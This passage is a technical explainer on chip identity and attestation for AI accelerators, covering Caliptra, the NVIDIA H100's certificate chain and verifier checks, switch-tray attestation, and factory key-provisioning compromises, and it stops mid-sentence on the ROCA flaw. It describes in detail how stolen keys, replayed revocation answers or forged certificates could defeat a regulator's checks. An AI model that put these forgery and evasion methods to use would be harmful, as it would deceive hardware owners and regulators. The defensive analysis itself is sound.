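Chip makers have usually designed their roots of trust separately and kept the details private. Caliptra is an attempt at a shared, public design. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA set it up in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Chip makers can build it into processors, GPUs and storage drives. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and produces its certificate chain in under 200 milliseconds, according to its specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

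Caliptra stores the unique device secret in fuses, encrypted with a key that only the hardware can access, so an image of the fuses alone would not reveal the secret. At a cold boot, the hardware decrypts the secret, uses it, and clears it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, in a draft of version 2.1, also describes a key vault for the unique device secret and the secrets and private keys derived from it. Software can have the hardware use these values in calculations but can't read them.

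Four key pairs follow from the unique device secret, each certified by the one before:

| Key pair | What it depends on in addition | Issuer of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID (initial device identity) | Nothing | The maker's CA, during manufacture |
| LDevID (local device identity) | Up to 256 bits that the owner can write into fuses after delivery | IDevID |
| First firmware key | Hash of the first changeable firmware, the debug state and the owner's public key | LDevID |
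| Runtime key | Hash of the runtime firmware | First firmware key |

Code in read-only memory derives the device identity key, or IDevID, before any changeable firmware runs, so firmware updates don't change it. The chip's debug state affects the keys below it because a chip with debugging unlocked may have the right firmware and still expose everything it processes. A verifier can see the debug state in the first firmware key's certificate. Caliptra can also derive further keys and sign with them for other parts of the chip, so an accelerator with its own SPDM software could use Caliptra to sign its answers.

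It is harder to find out which accelerators contain Caliptra. The 2025 specification covers data-centre GPUs and other accelerators. It lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. These could include the accelerators that Google and Microsoft design for themselves, but the specification names no accelerator. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists Caliptra as a component that gives each silicon package attestation and a unique identity. Bryankel writes of "broad adoption" but doesn't name any chips either.

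AMD's MI400 series, launched in 2026, could plausibly use Caliptra. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reported that these GPUs would support the attestation specification of the Open Compute Project, the industry group where Caliptra began. But a chip could support that specification with a different root of trust. In its launch announcement, AMD (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but not Caliptra. NVIDIA helped to found Caliptra, but its H100 has a proprietary root of trust. At the end of 2026, several large chip designers have publicly committed to Caliptra, but these announcements don't confirm that any particular accelerator contains it.

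### A flaw in the first code

A hash describes a piece of code as it was when the previous layer loaded it. If the code has a bug, an attacker may be able to take control of it afterwards, and the hash will still match the approved one.

If this happens to the bootloader in the worked example, its hash is still 158 and its secret is still 682. The attacker can run any main firmware, combine 682 with the approved hash of 308, and obtain 361, the genuine firmware's secret. With the bootloader's private key, the attacker can also sign certificates for layers that are not running. The verifier receives a complete chain containing only approved hashes.

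A flaw in the main firmware does less damage. It exposes 361, from which the attacker can compute the secret of any monitoring program. But the attacker can't work back to 682, and so can't compute the secret of a patched main firmware. The Trusted Computing Group therefore suggests updating the code responsible for a leak, which gives the chip new secrets from that layer upwards. This doesn't work for a flaw in read-only code or in the circuits, which can't be changed after the chip is made.

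Such flaws occur even in openly published designs. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for bugs in Caliptra and two other open-source projects, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. They told the agents what each project should protect, because many of the bugs cause no crash and look wrong only to someone who knows which callers the code should trust. In one bug that Caliptra's developers had already fixed, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges, which could let an unprivileged part of the chip read or write memory at addresses of its choice.

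The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the agents' findings as previously unknown security bugs. The count includes places where the code only lacks a required safeguard, such as erasing a secret after use, so not every bug would let an attacker steal a key. The researchers did not attack working chips. Thirty-seven of the bugs were in Caliptra's runtime firmware, its top layer, where a patch can still fix them. The other 27 were in five other sets of firmware and circuit designs.

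The search was also far from complete. In a separate test on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, the best result was finding 17 of them. According to Bryankel, outside firms had already done security reviews and formal verification of Caliptra. Closed designs, which fewer people can examine, probably don't have many fewer flaws.

One response is to prove that the first code to run is correct. Mihalcea describes DICE\*, an implementation of the scheme with a machine-checked proof, and reports that it runs as fast as an unverified version. It relies on verified libraries for cryptography and for the parts of the certificate format it needs. The proof holds only if the processor executes the code as written. The RP2350 did not do so when the prize-winners disturbed its power supply and fired a laser at it.

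### A leaked device secret

Someone who learns the unique device secret can derive the keys for every layer without exploiting a flaw in any of them. In the worked example, anyone with the number 417 and the list of hashes can compute every value on an ordinary computer, including the column for the patched firmware. The hashes aren't secret, and the attacker can hash each future release as soon as it comes out. Updating the firmware therefore changes the keys, but the attacker can compute the new ones too.

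The attacker can also reconstruct the device identity key and sign certificates for any firmware. The owner of a chip with Caliptra cannot replace that key, because the IDevID "is not renewable", as CHIPS Alliance acknowledges.

Caliptra's local identity (LDevID) partly protects against a thief who copied the secret before delivery, for example at the factory. When the chip arrives, its owner has it write new random bits into its fuses, and after a reset the chip has a different LDevID. The thief doesn't know these bits, so they can't compute the new key. The owner records the new public key and then accepts only certificate chains that include it.

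The owner has to record the new LDevID over a connection that the thief can't tamper with. At that point, the only evidence that the key is genuine is a signature made with the IDevID, and the thief can sign with the IDevID too. For the same reason, the owner must later refuse any other LDevID, even if it has a valid IDevID signature.

This arrangement assumes an honest owner and a dishonest supplier, whereas a regulator may face the opposite. The regulator itself would have to record the new key while in possession of the chip. Even then, an owner with a laboratory could attack the fuses. The extra bits sit in the same kind of fuses as the unique device secret, so a method that reads one can probably read the other.

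## How an NVIDIA H100 proves its identity, step by step

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 from a cloud company and attaches it to a confidential virtual machine. Before sending patient records to the GPU, the hospital wants evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs NVIDIA-approved firmware. A verifier program inside the virtual machine can get this evidence by exchanging a few messages with the GPU and NVIDIA's servers.

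Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University published the most detailed public account of the process. On a server with eight H100s, they attached one to a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU, so they added code to log the driver's messages to each part of the chip. For NVIDIA's closed-source software, they loaded modified libraries that recorded the calls it made. They also intercepted the functions that fetch certificates and attestation reports, and compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents.

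This method captures what enters and leaves the GPU, so it gives stronger evidence about the certificates and the verifier's checks than about what happens inside the chip.

### From power-on to running firmware

The security processors start in a fixed order, which an NVIDIA engineer gave in a 2024 forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*

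1. The external root of trust is a separate chip that some boards carry next to the GPU. Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736.
2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the GPU's internal root of trust.
3. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and exchanges commands with the driver.
4. SEC2 is the processor that NVIDIA designed for confidential computing.

The external chip controls the flash memory that holds the FSP's firmware, including updates to it. The chip checks the firmware, and then the FSP's read-only boot code checks it again. Firmware without a valid NVIDIA signature should fail both checks. If it does, the GPU never reaches attestation. The external chip can also report on the flash memory's contents through a separate management connection, without involving the server's main processor.

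The driver supplies the GSP's firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver waits for the FSP to finish starting, then sends it a single message with the memory address of the GSP's first firmware, a hash, a signature and the public key for checking the signature. The FSP checks this firmware and starts it. The firmware then checks and starts the resource manager, which runs the GPU from then on. On Ampere, the previous generation, the driver had to coordinate several stages on two processors.

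An attacker could also attach a public key, so the FSP must have some way to recognise NVIDIA's. The kernel documentation doesn't describe this step, but the FSP may compare the key with a hash stored in fuses, as NVIDIA's BlueField network processors do.

During start-up, the driver and the GSP also set up an encrypted session over SPDM. They agree on a shared secret and derive further keys from it (Gu and colleagues counted 44) to protect different kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. These session keys are separate from the keys that prove the GPU's identity.

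### The key that signs the report

The device identity key is a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA keeps the public key and, during manufacturing, destroys every copy of the private key except the one in the fuses. If there were other copies, the private key probably existed outside the chip for a time, which suggests that factory equipment generated it.

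The GPU signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key, not its device identity key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, as in DICE, and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key.

It is less clear which processor does this work. NVIDIA's patents name SEC2, its 2023 talk names the FSP, and the engineer in the forum thread wrote that a partition of the GSP signs the report. Gu and colleagues connect the device identity certificate with the GSP's read-only boot code, which also points towards the GSP.

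SEC2 might hold the device identity key while the GSP signs with the attestation key. But the GSP starts before SEC2, so it isn't obvious how the GSP's boot code could use a secret that only SEC2 can read. The claim that only SEC2 can access the key fuses is therefore doubtful.

### Five certificates and a substituted root

The verifier starts by collecting a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | What it certifies | Signed with | Where the verifier gets it |
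|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key created at boot | Device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU's device identity key | Provisioner's key | GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual GPUs | Model authority's key | Driver |
| Model | The authority above the provisioner | Root key | Driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | Its own key | Driver, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy |

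The driver can supply the upper three certificates, presumably because many GPUs share them. But the verifier can't assume that the driver is unaltered. The hospital may have built its virtual machine from someone else's disk image, with an altered driver that supplies a fake root certificate and a matching chain.

The verifier discards the root certificate from the driver and uses a copy it already has. It then checks the signatures from the device identity certificate upwards. In a forged chain, the model certificate fails because NVIDIA's root key never signed it. The verifier doesn't need its own copies of the model and provisioner certificates, since a forgery of either would fail against the certificate above it.

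The verifier also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a server returns a signed status of good, revoked or unknown for each certificate. According to Nertney, NVIDIA's remote verification service rejects the GPU's evidence if even one certificate has been revoked.

These answers are valid for a limited time. The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, and the sample query contains no nonce. A hostile host could record a "good" answer to such a query and replay it until it expired, even if NVIDIA had since revoked the certificate. A nonce in the query prevents this. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which describes the results of its current verification tools, includes a field that records whether the nonce in the answer matched, at least for the certificates behind the reference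 measurements.

### The nonce and the signed report

To challenge the GPU, the verifier then generates a random nonce (at least 128 bits, according to Nertney), which the driver passes to the GPU. The GPU returns an attestation report that contains the nonce and is signed with the attestation key.

The verifier checks that the nonce in the report matches the one it sent, so a report recorded during an earlier challenge fails. It then checks the signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. This check fails if anyone has changed any part of the report or if a different key signed it. NVIDIA's current software has separate error codes for these two failures. It also has one for mismatched firmware identifiers, which probably means that the firmware hash in the attestation certificate differs from the one in the report. That could happen if someone combined a certificate from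 one boot with a report from another, and the firmware had changed in between.

The report has space for 64 measurement records. Each contains a hash, its size and a code for the type of measurement. A separate block of data gives the driver and VBIOS versions. The VBIOS is the firmware in the card's flash memory.

The GPU stores the measurements in registers that firmware can extend but not overwrite. To extend a register, the hardware hashes its old value together with the new measurement and stores the result. If a register contains *r* and the GPU loads a component with the hash *m*, the register then contains H(*r*, *m*). If that component is malicious firmware, it can extend the register again, but it can't find a value that would turn H(*r*, *m*) into the result for the genuine component, because that would mean finding two inputs with the same hash.

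### Comparison with the reference measurements

The verifier uses the two version numbers in the report to download the matching reference measurements from NVIDIA. NVIDIA releases the VBIOS and driver separately, so each has its own file. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* gives the example file name NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, where GH100 is the H100's die and 535.104.05 is the driver version.

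Each file has its own signature and certificate chain. The verifier again supplies the root itself, checks the chain and its revocation status, and then checks the signature on the file. After that it compares each measurement in the report with the values that the files allow. The comparison can fail for several reasons:

- NVIDIA has no reference file for the version that the report names. The remote service then returns the message "Unsupported Driver Version".
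- Someone has altered the file, so its signature is wrong.
- NVIDIA has revoked the file's certificate.
- A measurement differs from every allowed value, for example because the GPU runs modified firmware.

The version numbers in the report determine which files the verifier downloads. A GPU with outdated firmware can therefore pass, because its measurements match the file for the outdated version, as long as NVIDIA still publishes that file and hasn't revoked its certificate. To exclude a version with a known flaw, the hospital has to set a minimum version in its own policy. Policies can also loosen the check. Nertney describes a step in which a verifier may accept a GPU despite a mismatch its owner already knows about.

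The name of the driver file is misleading. In another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the comparison still succeeded after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. The reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, which runs on the server's main processor.

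A hospital that relied on the GPU's report alone could approve a genuine GPU while a malicious driver read all the hospital's data, since the driver has the session keys. To detect this, the hospital also needs an attestation report from the main processor, which can cover the contents of the virtual machine. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines the two reports for an H200, a close relative of the H100. A separate service checks the reports from the virtual machine and the GPU, as well as a measurement of the AI application, and only then releases the keys for decrypting the data.

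Fuse measurements may also expose changes like those a developer made to older GA100 cards. The same change on an H100 should cause a mismatch if the H100's report covers the equivalent fuses and the reference files contain values for them.

### The decision to accept work

If every check succeeds, the verifier reports a positive result, and the user can switch the GPU into its ready state. Until then, a GPU in confidential mode doesn't accept programs written for CUDA, the platform on which nearly all software for NVIDIA's GPUs runs.

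The user decides whether to put the GPU in the ready state, and does so with a one-line command. This suits the hospital, which wants to keep a suspicious GPU locked. But an owner who wants to deceive a regulator could switch the GPU on after a failed check, or without any check. The ready state therefore gives a regulator no evidence that the GPU passed the check. The regulator would have to send a nonce and examine the signed report independently.

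### Who runs the verifier

The hospital can run NVIDIA's verifier inside its own virtual machine or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. Nertney lists 30 steps for the remote method. The hospital's software generates the nonce, collects the report and certificates from the GPU, and sends everything to the service over an encrypted connection. The service performs the checks described above and returns a signed token with the result and an expiry time. The certificate for the key that signs the token is valid for 24 hours. The hospital checks the token's signature and applies its own policy to the result.

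To guard against repeated reports, the service also stores each nonce for 24 hours, together with a hash of the GPU's public key, and rejects another request with the same combination. But each server instance keeps its own records, so a different instance might accept the repeat. The customer's main protection is still to generate a new nonce each time and check that the result refers to it.

Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, checks a virtual machine on an Intel processor together with the attached NVIDIA GPU, but it relies on NVIDIA's service to verify the GPU. For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that keeps copies of the reference measurements and revocation responses on the customer's premises. Nertney warns that local revocation data may be out of date.

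All these arrangements depend on NVIDIA, which made the chip, issued the certificates, publishes the measurements that count as correct, and decides which certificates to revoke. The hospital already has to trust NVIDIA's hardware, so this adds little to its risk. A state that distrusts NVIDIA gains less than it might expect from running its own verifier, because the root certificate, reference measurements and revocation answers would still come from the company.

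### What remains undocumented

Outsiders can't see how the GSP hands over to SEC2 during start-up, because the handover happens entirely inside the GPU. They also can't easily reproduce the measurements. The developer with the modified driver asked for a way to compute the expected values without querying a GPU, but the reply didn't include one. A verifier can confirm that a measurement is on NVIDIA's list, but has to trust NVIDIA about what the value represents.

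Gu and colleagues also examined the GPU's control registers, which a host can normally use to read and change settings. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of them. The researchers read all 4,194,304 positions in the registers' address range. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not publicly described what each of these 1,042 does, and the researchers ask the company to explain why the host still needs them.

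A GPU can pass every identity check and still leak some information about its work during the encrypted session. When the driver sends a command to the GSP, it encrypts the content but leaves details such as queue positions in plain text, where a hostile host can read them. By changing these positions, the host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The time that large memory transfers take can also reveal their size. Gu and colleagues reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA. None of them lets an impostor pass as a registered GPU.

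### From one GPU to a rack

The most powerful AI systems combine many GPUs in one rack. NVIDIA's GB200 racks contain compute trays, which hold the CPUs and GPUs, and switch trays, whose NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs. Checking only the GPUs would not verify the firmware in the switches, which carry the GPUs' data.

No single key can sign for a whole switch tray. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, separate chips sign for different components:

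| Signer | What its measurements cover |
|---|---|
| External root of trust for the management controller | Firmware of the small computer that manages the tray |
| External root of trust for the FPGA | Configuration of a reprogrammable logic chip |
| External root of trust for the processor | Firmware that starts the tray's own processor |
| External root of trust for each of the two NVSwitch chips | Firmware of that switch |
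| Trusted platform module (TPM) | Bootloaders of the tray's operating system and some of the firmware settings |

An external root of trust is a separate security chip that measures its own firmware and the two flash memories that store its component's firmware. It signs reports with its own key, so a valid report on an NVSwitch identifies the security chip beside the switch and describes the switch's firmware. An H100 instead signs with a key derived from its own fuses.

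The management controller collects the signed measurements over SPDM, and the verifier downloads them from the controller. A compromised controller can't alter a report without breaking its signature, but it could send an old report if the verifier doesn't choose the nonce and check it. One of the tray's two interfaces makes the nonce optional, and the controller generates one if the caller leaves it out. A remote verifier then gets a valid signature but can't tell whether the report is new, because the controller chose the nonce.

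NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* describes certificate chains that follow the DICE standard and lead to an NVIDIA root. The external chips support only NVIDIA's certificates, whereas the ConnectX-8 network adapter lets customers add their own chains.

The TPM has a separate certificate chain. Its attestation key is installed before delivery, and NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* shows three levels of authority above it: one at the provisioning facility, one for TPM identities in general, and NVIDIA's root. The TPM also contains a key, certified by the TPM's manufacturer, that is used to prove possession of the TPM. The verifier can't get the TPM's measurements from the management controller, so it has to request them from the tray's operating system over a different network connection.

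A verifier compares a tray's measurements with reference values much as it does for a GPU, but NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* describes a few complications. The reference values apply only when both flash memories hold the same firmware, so an uncompromised tray can fail the comparison in the middle of an update. The firmware for the management controller and the FPGA comes in one package, and a tray with only one of the two updated may match neither the old reference file nor the new one. The files also omit serial numbers, which differ from tray to tray. Two trays with the same firmware therefore match the same file, and a verifier can tell them apart only by their certificates or by checking their serial numbers against its own records.

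Checking the whole rack thus produces many separate results. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* defines a result format for switches, separate from the one for GPUs. Someone still has to decide which results are required and record which signers belong to which rack. Otherwise, an owner could present six valid reports from the security chips of six different trays as a report on a single tray.

### Blackwell and later chips

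The GPUs in a GB200 rack belong to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver starts both generations by sending one message to the FSP, and secure boot doesn't involve SEC2. But Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that can also start the GSP through SEC2 on Blackwell, and they suspect that NVIDIA is moving security functions into SEC2. A verifier written for the H100 therefore can't rely on later GPUs deriving their keys in the same place.

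The protection of traffic between GPUs has changed more visibly. When several H100s work together for one virtual machine, NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between each GPU and the main processor but, for performance reasons, not the traffic between the GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on eight Blackwell B200s with the links between the GPUs encrypted as well. With well-configured software, confidential mode reduced throughput by only about 1% to 3%. They assumed the system was secure and didn't measure how long attestation takes.

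NVIDIA's *User Guide* for its current attestation tools covers single Hopper GPUs and single or multiple Blackwell GPUs, but groups of Hopper GPUs need a separate verifier.

Trusted I/O, a further change, would let a GPU read and write the private memory of a confidential virtual machine directly. Currently, the driver and the GPU exchange encrypted data through shared memory that the host can also read. Asad and Grunseid still found this arrangement on their B200s in June 2026. Direct access makes admitting the wrong device more dangerous. Gu and colleagues describe a planned scheme in which a trusted component on the processor's side authenticates the GPU over SPDM and checks its measurements. It then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to admit the GPU. Linux gained initial support for this in February 2026.

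More of the hardware around the GPU can now answer such a challenge. NVIDIA lists SPDM attestation for the NVLink 6 switch chip and for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network adapters. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a BlueField-3 card signs with two roots of trust, an internal one for its main processor and network functions and an external one for its management controller.

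### AMD, Google and Intel

NVIDIA's documentation has gaps, but its main competitors appear to have published much less about identity keys in their accelerators. AMD has announced security features for its MI400 series but doesn't seem to have published a description of the certificate chain or a procedure for checking it.

Google hasn't said publicly whether its use of Caliptra extends to its TPUs, the accelerators it designs for its own data centres. Google rents TPUs out but mostly keeps them in its own buildings, so it has less need than NVIDIA to let outsiders verify individual chips.

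Intel documents attestation for its server processors in detail, but the only GPUs its Trust Authority service handles are NVIDIA's. A regulator that wanted to check accelerators from all four companies could build a verifier for the H100 from public documents and code. For the other three companies' accelerators, it would probably first have to ask the makers for the certificate formats, roots and reference measurements.

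## Issuing identities at the factory, and what a compromise there allows

The factory gives a chip its secret and its certificate in a step called provisioning, which happens once, usually on the machines that also test the chip. Every later identity check depends on this step. NVIDIA and most of its competitors design chips but don't run factories, so many of the people and machines involved may belong to other companies. Rambus' *Secure Key Provisioning Use Case* (2015) describes chip makers provisioning keys "in the open without encryption" on test equipment that contract manufacturers operated. Rambus was selling a remedy and had reason to stress the danger, but keys have leaked between maker and user several times.

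### From an untested die to a certified chip

The guide that CHIPS Alliance publishes for Caliptra, the open root of trust, describes the sequence in detail:

1. **Testing.** A new die has all its fuses at zero. The test equipment unlocks it, checks that its circuits work, and writes tokens into the fuses. The tokens act as passwords for moving the die to its next states.
2. **Secret.** The equipment moves the die into a manufacturing state and starts the procedure that writes the secret seed into fuses. The seed can come from outside or from a generator on the die.
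3. **Request.** The chip derives its device identity key and produces a certificate request containing the public key. The equipment reads out the request and forwards it.
4. **Signature.** A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds a signing key and calculates with it internally, checks the request and signs the certificate.
5. **Storage and locking.** The maker stores the certificate, and the equipment moves the die into its production state. This closes most of the debugging access. The die can't return to an earlier state, because fuses record each move.

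The chip can rebuild most of its certificate from data in its fuses, so the maker has to keep only the HSM's signature, which is 96 bytes long for a 384-bit elliptic-curve key.

The requester normally signs a certificate request with the new private key, which shows that it has that key. But as the Open Compute Project points out in a draft specification, this doesn't show that the request came from a particular device. Anyone with a laptop can generate a key pair and sign a request. Caliptra therefore adds an HMAC computed with another secret. The HSM needs the same secret to check the HMAC, so the secret exists in at least two places. If all chips of a model shared it, anyone with a leaked copy could produce acceptable requests on a laptop.

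### NVIDIA's issuing authorities

The root for a switch tray's trusted platform module has an intermediate authority under it, and NVIDIA keeps that authority's key at its headquarters. Several issuing authorities for each manufacturing facility sit under the intermediate authority and sign the certificates of individual modules.

This arrangement keeps the most powerful keys away from the factory floor. The key at headquarters signs a certificate only when NVIDIA sets up an issuing authority, whereas a facility's key signs one for every module. If someone steals one facility's key, NVIDIA can revoke that authority's certificate and leave the others in place, but genuine modules certified by that authority would then fail verification too.

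NVIDIA also publishes certificates for switch trays labelled "VR NVL", presumably the Vera Rubin generation that follows Blackwell. The list has one root, one intermediate authority and four issuing authorities, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. The names don't show where the four issuing authorities are, and the gaps in the numbering could mean that others exist or that NVIDIA reserves a block of numbers for each site.

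GPUs are less well documented. The H100 chain that Gu and colleagues recorded also has three authorities above the chip, so the lowest authority, the provisioner, may well be one of several at different facilities. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have confirmed this or said where the provisioner's key is. Someone with access to many H100s could compare their provisioner certificates, since two different ones would show that NVIDIA uses more than one issuing key.

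### Why an improper certificate passes

Suppose a technician replaces the public key in a GPU's certificate request with one from a laptop, and the HSM signs the result. A verifier later checks the certificate's contents and signature using the facility's public key. All three are what they would be if the laptop's key belonged to a real GPU, so the check succeeds.

The signature on a certificate proves that the facility's private key signed its contents. It can't show whether a die existed, whether the public key came from that die, or whether the person who started the process had permission. A thief with a copy of the facility's key can produce equally valid signatures. The thief can also backdate certificates, so rejecting those dated after the theft would not catch every forgery.

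What an attacker can do depends on what they obtain:

| What the attacker has | Can they impersonate an existing chip? | Can they create new identities? | Does on-die generation prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of injected secrets | Yes, any chip in the database | No | Yes |
| A facility's signing key | Only if the verifier doesn't check the chip's public key | Yes, without limit | No |
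| Access to the signing service | Only if the verifier doesn't check the chip's public key | Yes, while the access lasts | No |
| Knowledge of a weakness in the random number generator | Yes, any chip whose key they can guess | No | No |
| The root key | Only if the verifier doesn't check the chip's public key | Yes, and new issuing authorities too | No |

The condition about the public key matters because an attacker who can issue certificates can put a registered GPU's serial number in a new certificate. A verifier that looks up chips by serial number would accept that certificate unless it also compared the public key with the one in its register. The keys would differ because the attacker doesn't know the registered chip's private key and has to use another key pair.

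### A database of injected secrets

An attacker with a copy of the injected secrets can derive each chip's device identity key and answer challenges as that chip, using an ordinary computer and without ever having touched a GPU. The chips' certificates are already valid and the chips keep working, so their owners notice nothing.

RSA, an American security company, lost secrets of this kind in 2011. Its SecurID tokens display a login code that typically changes every 60 seconds. The token computes the code from the time and a secret seed, and the customer's server uses the same seed to check it. About 40 million tokens were in use. Intruders got into RSA's network by sending employees an infected spreadsheet. In March, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, wrote that the stolen information did not enable a successful direct attack on customers but could make the tokens less effective. In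 June, the company confirmed that attackers had used the information to try to break into the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and offered to replace customers' tokens. RSA's parent company, EMC, recorded a $66 million charge that quarter. RSA didn't say at the time exactly what it had lost, but former employees told *Wired* in 2021 that the intruders had copied seeds from the server where the company stored them.

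Secrets can also leak on the way to the customer. In February 2015, *The Intercept* reported, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence agencies had stolen SIM card keys in 2010. The main target was Gemalto, which made about two billion SIM cards a year. Each card shares a secret key with the mobile operator, so the maker has to send the operator a copy. The agencies searched the e-mails and file transfers of people who handled these keys. In one two-week period they collected about 85,000 keys from six e-mail accounts.

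Gemalto replied six days later that the agencies had probably attacked it, but had only got into its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It said that by 2010 it was using a secure transfer system with most customers. According to the documents, the agencies had taken 300,000 keys for a Somali operator's cards, but Gemalto said it had never sold cards to that operator. The agencies could still have taken those keys from another supplier.

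A GPU maker has less reason to keep a database of device secrets. RSA's customers and the mobile operators Gemalto supplied needed the secrets to check devices, but a verifier needs only a GPU's public key. Nertney says NVIDIA destroys the copies of the H100's private keys held outside the chip. This protects the keys from someone who breaks in later, but not from someone who copied them before they were destroyed.

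If the die generates its own secret, the factory has no database of secrets that could leak. The rest of the process stays the same, because someone still has to decide which public keys to certify.

### Leaked Android attestation keys

The longest-running leak of factory keys concerns Android phones. An app, such as a banking app, can ask the phone for a signed statement about its hardware and software. Google (2019) required makers of devices with Android 8 or later to install a batch key that Google provided. Many phones shared each key so that apps could not use it to track individual phones. According to a post in a forum thread about GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, the minimum is 100,000 devices per key (*attestation key provisioning server choice precisions for the noob that i am*).

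A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how these keys leak. A "keybox" is a file with the attestation key and its certificates. Makers often encrypt it so that only the secure hardware in one phone can open it. But development tools also accept unencrypted keyboxes, and some manufacturers or suppliers have used these beyond testing. Anyone who extracts such a file can load it into another phone, which then produces statements that look genuine. Hobbyists who have modified their phones buy and sell the files to get past apps' checks.

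Google can revoke a leaked key, but then honest owners' phones that share the key also fail attestation. Google's longer-term answer was to stop sending private keys to factories. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes a scheme in which the phone generates its own key pair and the factory collects only the public key. The phone later contacts Google's servers, which recognise the key and issue certificates that are generally valid for up to two months. Bires wrote that Android 13 would make this scheme compulsory, but A-SIT Plus says that Android 15 is the version that requires it.

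The H100's device identity key is unique to the chip, so revoking it affects only one GPU. But a leak would be harder to notice. According to community reports that A-SIT Plus cites, a traded keybox often lasts only days or a couple of weeks, because Google sees the same key on many devices. An owner who used a stolen GPU key only to answer a regulator's occasional challenge would not reveal the leak in this way.

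### A facility's signing key

Someone who steals a facility's signing key can create as many new identities as they like by generating a key pair, writing a certificate with a plausible model and serial number, and signing it. They can do this anywhere, without leaving a trace in the factory's records. They can't calculate the private keys of chips that the facility certified earlier, because the signing key wasn't used to generate those keys.

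This would defeat the identity check for the hospital renting an H100 in the cloud. A program with a forged identity could pose as a GPU, sign a false report with approved measurements, and receive the patient records. The hospital has no list of genuine GPUs that would reveal the fraud.

A regulator with a register of public keys is better protected, as long as it is careful about how chips enter the register. Suppose an owner buys 1,000 GPUs and must register them by submitting their certificates. The owner could submit 1,000 forged certificates instead and answer all future challenges from a single server. The real GPUs would never appear in the register, so the owner could move them freely. A regulator that got the list of public keys directly from the maker would reject the forgeries.

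The damage a stolen key can do also depends on what the verifier checks. NVIDIA's published intermediate certificate for "VR NVL" switch trays is specific to that product, so a stolen switch-tray key can't be used to fake a GPU if the verifier requires the GPU's chain to run through the GPU authority. The forgery might pass if the verifier checks only that the chain ends at an NVIDIA root that both products share.

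### The power to request certificates

An attacker who controls the test equipment or an operator's account may be able to get valid certificates without stealing the signing key. The HSM signs correctly formed requests from the right machine, so the attacker can submit their own public keys for it to certify.

The attacker can no longer issue identities once the maker closes the access to the signing service, but the certificates already issued remain valid. If the service takes a tenth of a second per signature, an attacker who goes undetected for an eight-hour night could obtain 288,000 identities and store them for years. A smaller number, mixed in with a normal day's production, would be harder to notice.

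Something similar happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. Intruders used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's domains that someone used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs, but the intruders could use the keys without removing them. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that DigiNotar stored most of its logs on the compromised servers and that someone had tampered with the logs. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of the discovery.

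### A weakened random number generator

On-die generation makes the chip's random number generator especially important, because it is the only source of the secret. Suppose a faulty generator can produce only 2^40 different values, about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who knows about the fault can compute the public key for each value and compare the results with the public keys in GPU certificates. A thousand processor cores, each computing 10,000 public keys a second, would finish in about 31 hours. The attacker could then look up the private key of every chip with the fault.

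A maker could search for such faults by looking for two chips with the same public key. But with 2^40 possible values and a million chips, the chance that at least one pair matches is only about one in three. A saboteur could make detection harder by having each chip encrypt its serial number with a key that only the saboteur knows and use the result as its secret in place of a random number. The secrets would all differ and pass statistical tests, but the saboteur could compute every one.

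The ROCA flaw, which researchers published in October 2017, shows how long such a weakness can go unnoticed. It affected security chips from the German company Infineon, including those in identity cards and trusted platform modules. The chips made RSA keys, an older kind than the H100's elliptic-curve keys. An RSA private key consists of two large secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. To find primes quickly on a small chip, Infineon's software considered only numbers of the form

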